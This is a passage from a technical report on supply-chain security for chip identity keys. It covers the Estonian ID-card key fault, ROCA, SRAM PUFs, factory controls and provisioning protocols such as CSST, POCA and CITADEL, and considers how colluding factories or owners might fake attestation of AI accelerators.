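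Parsovs reported the problem in February 2017, but the authorities took more than a year to confirm it. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* describes how the Estonian company Cybernetica then searched for other affected cards. These cards used RSA, a signature scheme in which the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Chips and programs choose primes in slightly different ways, which leaves statistical patterns in the products. Cybernetica and the University of Tartu found 74,581 cards whose public keys did not match the pattern left by the cards' own method of choosing primes.

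The keys came from machines in police service points, where people renewed their cards. Gemalto had configured the machines, and a police audit found that the agency did not know the machines were generating keys outside the cards, even though they were on its own premises. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica thought the motive was probably speed, because a card could take minutes or longer to generate a key.

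By the time the problem became public in May 2018, only about 12,500 of the cards were still valid. The police cancelled their certificates from 1 June and replaced the cards under warranty if they were not close to expiring, according to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*. ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* reports that the police later sued Gemalto for a contractual penalty of €152 million. Gemalto denied breaching the contract. Thales, which has since bought Gemalto, was due to take over production of Estonia's cards in November 2025, according to Estonia's information system authority, RIA (2025).

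The authorities knew of no misuse, and Gemalto may have deleted each key immediately after writing it to a card. Ansper doubted whether any investigation could settle the question.

The discovery was lucky because it depended on Gemalto's system making duplicates and on RSA keys carrying traces of the software that made them. Many newer chips, including those with OpenTitan or Caliptra, can use elliptic-curve keys, where the private key is a random number in a fixed range. If a factory generated such keys properly outside the chip, the public keys would show no pattern.

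### Extra chips and false yield figures

A foundry can run more wafers than the design house ordered, and a test company can report good chips as failures and sell them. In Semiconductor Engineering, Rambus describes such overbuilds and reworked rejects as common sources of grey-market chips. Rambus, which sells a remedy, gives an estimate of $75 billion for the world's counterfeit chips in 2019, but this includes used and fake chips, so we can learn little from it about overproduction alone.

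Yield fraud is hard to spot because nobody knows in advance exactly how many dies will work. Suppose a foundry makes 1,000 wafers with 60 large dies on each, and 80 percent of the dies work, giving 48,000 good chips. If the test company reports a yield of 78 percent, it can keep 1,200 of them, and the design house may attribute the difference to normal variation. Detailed test data for every die makes this fraud harder, but the test company produces that data too.

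AI accelerators are harder to overproduce than simple chips because each one needs several stacks of memory from another supplier. The design house can compare memory deliveries with the number of finished accelerators, so a factory would need its own source of memory to sell complete accelerators without authorization.

If the extra chips have no certificates, a buyer who asks for an attestation will reject them. The chips can still train and run AI models, however. A customer who wants unregistered accelerators would see the missing certificates as an advantage, unless the chips need a licence to run at full speed.

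### Organisational controls

Factories use several procedures against insiders and thieves. The table shows how far each one helps, and the reasons follow.

| Control | Copied device key | Certificate for a fake chip | Stolen class key or database | Extra chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual control | Against a lone insider | Only if the fraud needs a change to the HSM's rules | Against a lone insider | No |
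| HSM quotas and logs | Only if the copy came through the HSM | Limits the number | Only if the copy came through the HSM | Limits the number with certificates |
| Reconciling certificates with yield | No | Usually | No | Usually, if they have certificates |
| Destruction of records | Against later theft | No | Against later theft of a database | No |
| Site certification | Against outsiders and careless staff | Against outsiders and careless staff | Against outsiders and careless staff | If auditors check stock and scrap |

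Dual control means nobody can perform a sensitive operation alone. For example, an HSM may require three of five administrators' smart cards before it exports a key or accepts new software. This would stop one dishonest administrator, but it would not have helped in Estonia, where key generation was apparently part of the company's own process. It also would not stop an operator who uses the HSM normally but sends it an emulator's public key.

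A quota limits the damage from such requests. If the order is for 46,800 chips, the design house can authorise the HSM to sign at most 47,000 certificates. If every delivered chip has a real certificate, at most 200 can be false. The HSM can also keep a numbered log of everything it signs, with each entry containing a hash of the previous one, so that gaps and alterations are easy to detect. The design house needs its own copy of the log, because an OSAT that controls the only copy could withhold it. Even a perfect log shows only which public keys the HSM signed, not whether they came from real chips.

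Reconciliation compares the log with the physical chips:

certificates issued = certified chips delivered + certified chips scrapped + certified chips still in stock

Scrap is difficult to account for because an OSAT that has certified 100 emulators can report that 100 chips failed after they received their certificates. The design house can revoke those certificates and demand the failed chips back. Revocation is more reliable, since the design house cannot tell which certificate belonged to a dead chip, and the OSAT could return rejects that never had one.

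A factory that injects keys can delete its copies once the chips have passed their tests, which reduces what a later intruder can steal. Witnesses can sign a statement that the factory erased the files they saw, but they cannot rule out another copy. Deletion is impossible where someone needs the shared secret to run a service, as SK Telecom did. Deletion also does not protect a class key, because every chip in the class still contains it.

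Outside auditors examine all these procedures when they certify a site. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs a Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS) for sites that produce SIM cards. Its auditors check areas such as building access, staff and key handling. An evaluation under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, can include visits to the sites where a company designs and makes a chip. Flashbots objects that Common Criteria also rewards companies for keeping their designs secret, which makes independent checks harder.

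In the United States, the Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits trusted suppliers of chips for military use, with separate categories for design, photomasks, fabrication, packaging and testing. The scheme covers more of the supply chain than an audit of a single provisioning site does. But most of the manufacturing processes it has covered are older than those used for AI accelerators, and a foreign government has little reason to rely on suppliers that the US military has approved.

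Audits work best against weaknesses that a company has no reason to hide, such as poor locks or missing records. Gemalto said in 2015 that outside organisations regularly audited and certified its products and processes. According to dates given by the Estonian authorities, police service points were still renewing cards with keys generated outside the chip at that time. Parsovs's doctoral thesis found that security audits missed the practice for five years, according to Harrik, a journalist who covered the thesis.

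Margus Arm of Estonia's information system authority replied that an audit checks whether a process meets its requirements, so it cannot find a problem if the requirements are wrong. That is true in general but does not explain this failure, because the contract required the card to generate its own keys. To catch the breach, an auditor would have had to examine the software in the renewal machines or analyse the public keys, as Parsovs did.

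Parsovs concluded that procedural audits were not an effective defence and that Estonia needed a technical design that stays secure even if the manufacturer is malicious. He suggested threshold cryptography, which splits a private key into shares so that no holder can sign alone. A manufacturer that copied the share in a card would still need a share held elsewhere, such as on a state-run server. He thought this would take considerable further research.

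## Generating the key inside the chip

The thieves who targeted SIM cards and SecurID tokens looked for copies of keys outside the devices. A chip that generates its own key leaves no such copy. It can draw a random value once from a true random number generator (TRNG) and burn it into one-time programmable (OTP) memory that no other circuit can write and no software can read. Or it can use a physical unclonable function (PUF) to derive the same secret from manufacturing variation each time it starts, without ever storing it.

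### Random numbers from electrical noise

A TRNG begins with a noise source, a small circuit whose output depends on physical effects that nobody can predict. Its raw bits usually have flaws, such as more ones than zeros. Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, the US standard for these circuits, measure quality as min-entropy:

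*H* = −log₂ *p*_max

where *p*_max is the probability of the most likely output. A fair bit has a min-entropy of 1, while a bit that is 1 nine times out of ten has only 0.15. An attacker who guesses the most likely key succeeds with probability 2^(−*H*), so a long key with little min-entropy is still weak.

A second circuit, the conditioner, compresses many weakly random bits into fewer, more random ones. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes a conditioner that hashes 512 four-bit samples, or 2,048 raw bits, into a 384-bit seed. For the seed to be fully random, the raw bits need at least 384/2,048, or about 0.19, bits of min-entropy each. At the expected 50,000 raw bits per second, one seed takes about 41 milliseconds, so the TRNG adds little to the chip's time on the tester.

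Health tests run on the raw bits, because the output of a hash function looks random even if the noise source has died. OpenTitan uses four:

- The repetition count test looks for a signal that is stuck at one value.
- The adaptive proportion test looks for too many ones or too many zeros.
- The bucket test looks for a four-bit value that comes up too often.
- The Markov test counts changes between neighbouring bits, which catches a pattern such as 010101.

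The generator delivers its first full-quality seed only after two consecutive blocks of samples pass testing. By default, it stops and raises an alarm after two failed blocks in a row. OpenTitan also has a faster start-up mode that tests only 384 bits and skips the conditioner, so a chip should leave this mode before it creates a permanent key. Intel lists similar parts for the generator in its Xeon E5 v4 processors, but the conditioner uses the AES cipher instead of a hash.

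Most chips then feed the seed into an algorithm that produces as many random-looking numbers as the software needs but cannot add entropy. NIST's 2025 *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* allows a generator with no noise source, which receives one seed in its lifetime over a physically secure channel. A chip with such a generator would appear to generate its own key, but anyone who kept the seed could compute the same key. A design house that wants self-generated keys therefore has to check that the noise source is on the chip.

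The value also has to reach OTP memory without anyone copying it. In OpenTitan's published firmware, signed software draws the value and writes it to the memory, so the processor briefly handles the secret. Flashbots propose a stricter layout in which only wires from the TRNG can write to the memory, and only after the chip has disabled every other way of reading the TRNG. They cite Apple's Secure Enclave as a chip that keeps its key in fuses, but warn that blown fuses are fairly large and hard to defend against a physical attacker.

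### When the randomness is weak

Suppose a design fault leaves only 40 unpredictable bits in each chip's seed, although the chip turns the seed into a 256-bit key. A million chips form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of sharing a seed. The expected number of pairs with the same key is

(10⁶ × 999,999 / 2) / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

With 128 unpredictable bits, it would be about 10⁻²⁷.

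A manufacturer that searched its million certificates for duplicates would have about a 64 percent chance of finding none, and might conclude that the keys were sound. But an attacker who understood the fault could compute the public key for each of the 1.1 trillion seeds and look it up in the list of certificates. At an assumed 100,000 keys per second per processor core, 1,000 cores would finish in about three hours. The attacker would then have the private key of every chip without needing physical access to any of them.

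Weak randomness is common in devices on the internet. *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (Reaz and Wunder, 2025) cites a 2019 Keyfactor study of 75 million RSA certificates. One in 172 was open to an attack that reveals the private key, mainly because of poor random numbers, and many of these belonged to routers, firewalls and similar devices. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes. If two devices happen to share one prime, anyone can quickly find it by computing the greatest common divisor of their products.

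### ROCA

Good random numbers are not sufficient either. In 2017, researchers published an attack, now known as ROCA, on RSA keys that Infineon's security chips had generated. The keys could have stayed inside the chips for their whole lives, unlike the Estonian keys that Gemalto's machines made outside the cards, and they would still have been insecure. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found the cause in Infineon's software library, which constructed each prime as

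*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is a known number, the product of the first several dozen or more primes, and only *k* and *a* are random. Infineon probably chose this form because it is a quick way to find primes. For a 512-bit RSA key, each prime is 256 bits long, but *k* and *a* together have only 99 bits.

Trying every combination would still take too long. The researchers used a method by Don Coppersmith, which can calculate the rest of a prime from about half of its bits. They replaced *M* with a smaller divisor of *M*, which still fixed enough of the prime for Coppersmith's method but left far fewer values of *a* to try. According to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), breaking a 1,024-bit key took at most 45 minutes and $76 of rented computing, and breaking a 2,048-bit key took at most 17 days and $40,300.

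Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected, including identity cards, passports and security chips in computers. Some of these devices had passed demanding Common Criteria evaluations. Companies that built products on the library received it only as compiled code, even for certification. The researchers worked out the structure without the code, using statistics on keys they had generated and exported.

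Elliptic-curve keys avoid this kind of fault because the chip does not have to construct primes. The chip still needs good random numbers and correct code to turn them into keys.

### Keys from manufacturing variation

The most common kind of PUF uses SRAM, the fast memory found in almost every processor. An SRAM cell is two inverters connected in a loop, so it has two stable states, 0 and 1. Tiny differences between the transistors make most cells return to their own earlier state each time the power comes on. The resulting pattern differs from chip to chip, even on the same wafer. A PUF needs these stable cells, but a few cells are so evenly balanced that noise determines their state. Wang, Guin and Singh use those cells to generate random numbers in *Aging-Resilient SRAM-based True Random Number Generator for Lightweight Devices*.

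Some cells change between starts, so the chip cannot use the pattern directly as a key. It needs an error-correcting code, which turns *k* bits into a longer codeword of *n* bits so that a decoder can recover the original even if a few bits flip. *On Error Correction for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2015) describes the standard procedure. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ.

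1. At enrolment, which happens once, the chip reads its start-up pattern *r*.
2. It picks a random codeword *c* and stores *h* = *r* ⊕ *c*. This is the helper data.
3. At a later start, it reads a slightly different pattern *r*′ = *r* ⊕ *e*, where *e* marks the errors.
4. It computes *r*′ ⊕ *h* = *c* ⊕ *e*, which is the codeword with the same errors. The decoder removes them and returns *c*.
5. The chip computes *r* = *c* ⊕ *h* and hashes it to get the key.

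This combination of error correction and hashing is called a fuzzy extractor. The chip can keep the helper data *h* in ordinary memory, because someone who reads it still doesn't know which of the 2^*k* codewords the chip picked. The key therefore has at most *k* bits of min-entropy, however long the pattern is.

After making the key, the chip has to overwrite the pattern in the SRAM so that software can't read it. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary reset of a microcontroller often leaves the SRAM powered, so the pattern returns only after a full loss of power.

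### How much error correction a key needs

The simplest code repeats each bit seven times, and the decoder takes a majority vote. Suppose each cell has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The vote fails if at least four of the seven cells are wrong:

35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ + 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.00019

A 256-bit key is useless if a single bit is wrong. Even at an error rate of 0.019 percent per bit, the chance of at least one wrong bit is 1 − (1 − 0.00019)²⁵⁶, or about 5 percent. The chip would generate the wrong key and fail its attestation in about one start in 20.

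Better codes use the cells more efficiently. A Golay code encodes 12 bits as 24 and corrects up to three errors. A designer can first apply a short majority vote, then use the Golay code to correct the remaining errors, as *PUF for the Commons* (2023) does on real devices.

The error rate depends heavily on the chip and its temperature. Zeinzinger and colleagues tested 14 boards of each of two closely related microcontrollers, using reference patterns taken at 25 °C. At that temperature, an average of 3.9 percent of cells differed from the reference on one model and 4.2 percent on the other. At 50 °C the averages were 5.4 and 7.7 percent, and the worst reading was 11.4 percent. Cold had a similar effect, because errors increase with the difference from the temperature at enrolment. A factory that enrols chips on a hot tester therefore makes cold starts less reliable.

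The following calculation shows how three codes would cope with a 5 percent error rate and with the worst reading.

| Code | Cells for a 256-bit key | Failed starts at 5% errors | Failed starts at 11.4% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-fold vote | 1,792 | 4.8% | 68% |
| Three-fold vote, then Golay | 1,584 | 0.06% | 20% |
| Five-fold vote, then Golay | 2,640 | 0.00004% | 0.5% |

These figures assume that cells fail independently, which is optimistic. *DUFT* (Imam, Zafar and Munir, 2026) measured two SRAM parts and found that errors cluster. If errors were independent, the variance in the number of errors per block of 16,384 cells would roughly equal the mean, but it was about twice the mean on one part and five times the mean on the other. The paper therefore chose a code that could correct the average number of errors plus six standard deviations.

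Another approach is to leave out unreliable cells at enrolment. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports error rates of 1 percent at 25 °C, 1.3 percent at 40 to 80 °C, and 1.7 percent after five hours of ageing. With so few errors left, a code that corrects one error per block was enough. However, a five-hour ageing test is little evidence of how reliable a chip will be over five years of use.

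The best long-term evidence is a two-year test under normal conditions, described in *Long-term continuous assessment of SRAM PUF and source of random numbers* (2020) by Wang, Selimis and colleagues at Intrinsic-ID, a company that sells SRAM PUFs. Reliability fell, but by less than earlier tests that sped up ageing with heat and high voltage had suggested. The company has an interest in this result, but its method is closer to real use than accelerated ageing is. Both this study and the temperature tests used cheap, ordinary parts. Other measurements have found a larger ageing effect in 16-nanometre SRAM than in 28-nanometre SRAM. Current AI accelerators use smaller processes than either, so their designers would need to test their own silicon.

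### What the helper data gives away

More error correction means more helper data, and helper data contains information about the pattern. *SecuCode* (2018) gives a simple bound. If a fraction *b* of the cells start as 0 and the code has length *n* and carries *k* bits, the min-entropy left after the helper data becomes public is at least

−*n* log₂ max(*b*, 1 − *b*) − (*n* − *k*)

With perfectly balanced cells, the seven-fold vote has *n* = 7 and *k* = 1, which leaves 7 − 6 = 1 bit for each bit of the key. If 55 percent of the cells start as 0, the guarantee falls to 0.04 bits per key bit. For a 256-bit key, that totals about 10 bits, which would be worthless.

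The real loss is smaller in this example. An attacker who knows about the bias can use each group of seven helper data bits to guess the corresponding key bit correctly about 61 percent of the time. This leaves about 184 of the 256 bits, which is still secure. Researchers work on better estimates because of gaps like the one between 10 and 184. For example, *Efficient Bound for Conditional Min-Entropy of Physical Unclonable Functions Beyond IID* (2020) gives a practical bound for cells that do not all have the same bias.

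On real chips, *PUF for the Commons* found that the key had 182 bits of entropy after a single Golay code but only 82 after 13 repetitions. Five repetitions gave an acceptable balance between security and reliability. A designer can also remove the bias before enrolment, as *A Novel Key Generation Scheme Using Quaternary PUF Responses* (2021) explains. Von Neumann's method does this by reading the cells in pairs, discarding pairs with two equal bits, and keeping the first bit of each remaining pair. Its basic form discards at least three quarters of the cells.

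Imam and colleagues show how much SRAM a careful design needs. At high temperatures, an average of 42 out of every 96 cells were too unstable to use. The other 54 yielded only about 19 bits of min-entropy after a deduction for helper data, so a 128-bit secret required 672 cells. Even a small chip has far more SRAM than this, so most of the effort goes into measuring the cells properly and building the decoder.

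Helper data also needs protection against changes. An attacker can learn about the pattern step by step by altering the helper data and checking whether the chip still produces the right key. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) warns that some codes and decoders do not withstand this attack. It takes many attempts, but someone who has the chip in a data centre for years can make them. Storing the helper data in OTP memory would make it much harder to alter.

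### Who could still learn the key

A malicious designer could replace the noise source with a counter and encrypt each count with a key that only the designer knows. The output would pass every health test, and the designer could reproduce it. Sönmez Turan and colleagues state that their validation assumes a good-faith effort by the developer, so it isn't meant to catch this fraud. Flashbots note that a tester can sample a TRNG and check the distribution of its output, but that check would miss the substitution. Detecting it would require inspecting the design and the silicon.

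Test functions are a more ordinary risk. The US standard calls for a way to read the raw noise so that laboratories can measure it, but lets designers disable this access in normal operation. OpenTitan also lets firmware turn off the health tests and insert its own bits in place of the noise. This helps engineers test the chip, and the chip can disable part of the function at start-up. But anyone who can run their own firmware while bits can be inserted could give the chip a key they already know. Leaving a debug port open during key generation is just as dangerous, because it may expose the key in the processor's memory.

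A PUF is most vulnerable during enrolment. In experiments, researchers usually copy the start-up patterns to a computer for analysis. If a factory did the same and calculated the helper data on the tester, it would have a copy of every secret, and the PUF would lose its main advantage over key injection. The chip should instead calculate the helper data itself and erase the reference pattern, as in Imam and colleagues' design. Even with that design, anyone who can read the SRAM directly at start-up needs only 24,576 reads to copy all three memory chips and compute every secret derived from them.

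Some systems use PUFs without deriving a key. A server records the chip's responses to many different inputs, then later sends one of those inputs again and checks that the response matches. The recorded responses are a database of secrets, much like SK Telecom's SIM keys, so this method is a poor choice for a chip that needs only an identity.

A PUF can also protect a secret that has to come from outside the chip. In the Intel patent *Secure provisioning of secret keys during integrated circuit manufacturing*, Gotze, Iovino and Li (2017) consider an operator who secretly installs a corrupt test program to collect keys. In their scheme, the chip derives a key pair from its PUF at one test site and sends out the public key, encrypted with a key built into the design. The key provisioning system encrypts a secret with this public key. A tester at another site passes the encrypted secret to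 the chip, which decrypts it and burns it into its fuses. Neither tester has access to the unencrypted secret, but the system that generates it does.

PUFs have an advantage against someone who opens the chip later, because the key does not exist while the power is off. Trying to physically examine a PUF may destroy the key in special designs, such as PUFs that form part of a tamper-detecting enclosure. Flashbots say this of PUFs in general, which is too strong for ordinary SRAM. Imam and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot probe the SRAM cells at start-up.

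### At the factory or at first use

A chip with a true random number generator (TRNG) can generate its key at final test or after it reaches its owner. Flashbots favour the later option because packagers, board assemblers and distributors then never handle a chip that contains a key, though they could still tamper with its circuits.

Delaying enrolment does not protect a PUF key in the same way, because manufacturing variation fixes the PUF's pattern in the foundry. A factory worker who reads the raw pattern through an open test port can calculate the key even if the owner enrols the chip a year later. Flashbots recommends combining a TRNG with a PUF, so that an attacker needs both secrets.

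The main argument for the factory is that the manufacturer can certify the key while the chip is on its own test line. It can also reject chips whose noise source fails the health tests before anyone buys them. If the key appears only at first use, someone else has to vouch for it:

- The chip can sign the new public key with an identity key from the factory. This works remotely, but the new key then inherits the weakness of the old one, because anyone with a copy of the factory key could approve a false new key.
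- The owner can connect directly to the chip, read out the public key and add it to a private registry. This is enough for a company that wants to protect its own data. A regulator could not rely on it, since the owner could register a key from an emulator.
- An inspector whom both sides accept can watch the chip generate its key and record the public key. This requires a visit, and the inspector has to know that the chip is genuine.

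In AI governance, the chip's owner may have the strongest reason to cheat. At first use, the owner controls the chip's power, temperature and surroundings, and could try to disturb the noise source or read the key as the chip creates it. A sensible compromise is to generate one key at the factory and another at installation, in front of an inspector, and to require signatures from both keys. An attacker who had copied only one of the keys could not then forge a report.

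## Proving that a chip is genuine before it holds a key

Whoever certifies a chip's first key must know that the key came from a chip. On an outsourced test floor, the design house's HSM exchanges messages with whatever the OSAT has connected to the tester. That might be a new chip or an emulator, which would then receive the certificate or secrets meant for a chip.

A chip with a certified identity key can prove that it is genuine with a signature, but a new chip at first power-on has no unique secret that anyone else has on record. A PUF does not help yet, because the HSM has no record of the chip's responses and cannot distinguish them from ones that the OSAT made up. PUF protocols usually start with someone recording those responses in a secure place, and an outsourced factory is not secure.

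The opposite check, in which the chip authenticates the HSM, is easy. The HSM signs its messages with a private key, and the chip needs only the matching verification key in its circuit to check them.

A chip replies to a challenge *n* with *C*(*n*, *v*), where *C* is the function its circuit computes and *v* is the chip's own random bits or PUF pattern. Anyone who knows *C* can make up a value for *v* and compute a reply. The HSM has no record of the real *v*, so it cannot distinguish that reply from a genuine chip's by its content, however elaborate the protocol. The design house therefore has to keep part of *C* secret from whoever runs the tester, set a deadline that only the real circuit can meet, or have someone it trusts check what is in the socket.

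### A secret in the circuit

OpenTitan's factory flow relies on keeping secret the circuit function that gives the chip and the HSM their shared key *k*_auth. The OSAT handles the chips but should not be able to compute *k*_auth without the layout. The foundry has the layout but no contact with the HSM, so OpenTitan has to assume that the two do not collude. It mentions "some mitigations" without naming them.

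If the foundry and the OSAT collude, the foundry can work out the function from the layout and give it to the OSAT, which can then write a program that passes the check. Since every chip of the design contains the same function, the foundry has to share it only once. One engineer with access to the layout could do so without the company's knowledge, and a government with power over both companies could order them to cooperate. The assumption that they won't collude is weaker still if one company does both jobs. TSMC, for example, packages many of the AI accelerators it fabricates.

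Camouflaging makes gates with different functions look alike under a microscope. It may stop someone who opens a finished chip from working out the circuit, but the foundry has to know what each gate does in order to make it. *Testing the Trustworthiness of IC Testing* (Yasin, Sinanoglu and Rajendran, 2016) showed that test data can also reveal camouflaged gates. The design house calculates this data from the true circuit, so it limits what the hidden gates could be. The attack worked against every existing method of choosing which gates to camouflage, even when the test equipment compressed the data. An OSAT without the layout may therefore know more about the circuit than the design house expects.

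Intel has patented an industrial variant of the hidden secret. Gotze, Li and Iovino (2014), in *Fuse attestation to secure the provisioning of secret keys*, wanted to keep production keys out of prototypes, which may have debugging features enabled. Their chip contains a global key, *k*_global, set by metal connections and shared by all chips from the same masks or design. It also derives a key of its own, *k*_PUF, from a PUF. The exchange has three messages:

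1. The chip sends its identifier in readable form, along with the identifier and *k*_PUF encrypted with *k*_global. If the two identifiers match, the server accepts that the sender knows *k*_global and is therefore a real chip.
2. The chip sends its fuse settings and identifier, encrypted with *k*_PUF. The server checks whether these settings are allowed in a production chip of that model.
3. If they are, the server sends a new secret key, encrypted with *k*_PUF, for the chip to store in its fuses.

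The second message would close the gap in OpenTitan's published flow, where the chip's message has no field for its manufacturing state. But the scheme depends even more on its shared secret than OpenTitan's flow does. An OSAT that learned *k*_global from the foundry could decrypt *k*_PUF from a recording of the first message, then use it to decrypt the new key in the third. It would have copies of real chips' keys without altering any messages. A leak of OpenTitan's *k*_auth would be less harmful because it would not let the OSAT decrypt old recordings.

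### Chips that stay locked

Another line of research tries to make chips useless until the design house has approved them. Jarrod Roy, Farinaz Koushanfar and Igor Markov proposed EPIC in 2008. The designers insert extra XOR gates into the circuit, each with one input for a key bit. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if the key bit is 0 and inverts it if the key bit is 1, so a chip with the wrong key computes nonsense. This is called logic locking. The correct key is not in the layout, and the chip receives it as follows:

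1. The chip generates a key pair when it first powers up.
2. The foundry signs the chip's public key and sends it to the design house.
3. The design house encrypts the unlocking key for that chip, signs the result and returns it.
4. The chip checks the signature, decrypts the unlocking key and applies it to the gates.

These messages don't prove that a chip generated the key pair. The foundry could submit its own public key and then read the unlocking key. Because EPIC uses the same unlocking key for the whole design, the foundry could use it to make a version of the chip without the locks. Someone who has a working chip may not need this deception. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST white paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), describes attacks that search for the key by comparing the locked design with the behaviour of a working chip.

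In *CSST*, Rahman, Forte and colleagues raise a more practical objection to EPIC and similar schemes. The factory has to unlock the chips before it can test them, so it can report a falsely low yield, ask for more keys and sell the surplus chips. EPIC also requires an RSA decryption circuit in every chip.

Secure split test, which Gustavo Contreras, Tauhidur Rahman and Mohammad Tehranipoor published in 2013, keeps the chips locked during testing and scrambles the results. Only the design house can tell whether a chip has passed. In the original version, the foundry had to send a number from each die to the design house and wait for a test key before it could continue. The OSAT then had to do the same after packaging. Rahman and colleagues removed this wait in 2014 with the Connecticut secure split test, or CSST:

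1. At wafer sort, each chip draws a random number *q* and stores it in OTP memory. It sends out *q* encrypted with the design house's public key. Inside the chip, *q* locks the circuit and scrambles the test output.
2. The foundry tests every die, then sends all the identifiers, encrypted numbers and scrambled results in one batch.
3. The design house decrypts each *q*, calculates what a working chip with that number would have produced, and tells the foundry which dies passed.
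4. After packaging, the design house sends a new random number that changes the scrambling. The OSAT therefore cannot skip the second test and send in the old results.
5. The OSAT tests the chips and sends the new results in one batch. The design house returns a separate unlocking key for each good chip, up to the number it ordered.

The lock uses two parts of the random number, *q*₁ and *q*₂. Each locking gate receives a signal bit *b* and outputs

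*b* ⊕ *q*₁ ⊕ *q*₂ ⊕ *u*

where *u* is a bit of OTP memory with a known starting value, such as 0. While *u* is 0, the gate inverts the signal wherever *q*₁ and *q*₂ differ. The unlocking key is *u* = *q*₁ ⊕ *q*₂, which cancels both and leaves *b*. Since each chip has its own *q*, a key for one chip does not unlock another.

Rahman and colleagues simulated 40 chips for each of two standard test circuits. Ideally, half the bits of the scrambled output differ from the true output, because a larger or smaller difference would reveal information. With extra XOR gates on a tenth of the test outputs, the original version changed only 9 to 10 percent of the bits, while CSST changed 29 to 44 percent. With more gates, both approached 50 percent. For a chip with 10 million gates, they estimated that CSST would add 0.02 to 1.6 percent to the area, depending mainly on the size of the scrambling circuit.

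These measurements show that the results look random to someone who does not know *q*, but not that they came from a chip. The foundry has the layout and can extract the public key, so it could choose its own *q*, encrypt it, and simulate a working chip, just as the design house does to check the answer. The simulated results would probably pass. The foundry would gain little from the unlocking key, which works only with the *q* it made up. But if the design house also issued a certificate to every chip that passed, the foundry would get a certificate for a chip that does not exist. CSST is therefore better suited to controlling how many chips work than to certifying identities.

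### A deadline for the reply

Sami, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *POCA*, addressed the first power-on directly, with a challenge that the chip has to answer quickly. Sami, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SAP*, built the protocol into a larger security block and assumed that nobody can hide a secret in a circuit from the foundry. The response comes from a shift register, a row of memory cells that passes bits along at each step and feeds a combination of them back into the row. The exchange works as follows:

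1. The design house calculates many challenges with their correct responses and time limits, and sends them to the HSM through a secure channel.
2. The HSM picks an unused challenge, which consists of a starting value and a number of steps. It sends this to the chip and starts a timer.
3. The chip runs the shift register to get the response *w*. It also generates a private key *x* and a public key *X* = *xG*.
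4. The chip sends (*X* ‖ H(*X*)) ⊕ *w*, where H is a hash function. The tester passes this on without being able to read *X*.
5. The HSM stops the timer and rejects a late reply. Otherwise it uses its stored copy of *w* to recover *X* and checks that the hash matches.
6. The HSM sends its own public key *Y* = *yG*. Both sides compute *xY* = *yX* and use the result to encrypt everything that follows.

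An attacker who can compute *w* before the deadline can send their own public key in place of the chip's. Learning *w* after the deadline reveals only a public key, so old recordings stay secret. A 160-bit challenge has too many possible values for anyone to prepare a table of all the answers, so an imitation would have to run the calculation each time.

*SAP* argues that a program cannot do this in time because software is slower than hardware. This is reasonable for simulating a whole chip, but the response depends on only one small circuit. If the chip runs the shift register at 100 MHz, a million steps take 10 milliseconds. An optimised program that needed ten processor cycles per step would finish in 2 milliseconds at 5 GHz. A colluding OSAT could also copy the circuit into an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can configure. A faster clock or a larger circuit would make imitation harder,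 but the deadline also has to allow for delays in the tester. The design house would need to compare the chip with the fastest imitation it can build, rather than with ordinary simulation software.

An overproduced chip can pass the check because it is genuine, so *SAP* limits the damage with an HSM quota. Once a chip has passed, the HSM can use the encrypted channel to inject keys or record PUF responses. It can also detect a used chip presented as new by reading two oscillators that age at different speeds. The block is a fixed state machine without its own processor. A chip that generates its own identity key already needs most of the other parts, such as a TRNG, a hash circuit and elliptic-curve arithmetic, so the added cost should be modest.

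### CITADEL and the trusted HSM

Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks*, present CITADEL, a security subsystem with a small processor that coordinates several protections. They are concerned that a test site might copy a new chip's identifier and register a counterfeit under it. Registration has four steps:

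1. The HSM gives the chip a communication key.
2. The chip reads PUF cells scattered through its components, combines the responses with XOR, and hashes the result to get a 256-bit identifier.
3. It encrypts the identifier with the communication key and sends it to the design house's online database.
4. The database rejects an identifier that is already registered. Otherwise it records the chip and accepts no second registration.

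The database later supplies the keys that unlock the chip's logic. Each change of owner or manufacturing stage also needs its own 256-bit key, so a recycler cannot simply return a retired chip to service.

In CITADEL, Raj and colleagues assume that a trusted HSM handles first power-on, and compare it to a cash machine that criminals might destroy but cannot corrupt. But a cash machine recognises customers by their bank cards, and a new chip has no equivalent. The chip is physically inside the HSM during registration, which would stop a program on a distant computer from impersonating it. The HSM would still need a way to detect a package that contains a different circuit. It would also have to be part of the test equipment, since an OSAT cannot move thousands of chips by hand into a separate machine.

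CITADEL added an average of 10.5 to 17.5 percent to the area and 10.9 to 17.9 percent to the power of three experimental chip designs. Those designs were small. The subsystem takes up about 0.76 square millimetres in a 45-nanometre process, which would be about 0.1 percent of an 800-square-millimetre AI accelerator die, and less in a modern process. The connections to each protected component add more area, from 0.7 percent of the component's area for an encryption circuit to 5.9 percent for a simple input and output block.

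### When the foundry and the OSAT work together

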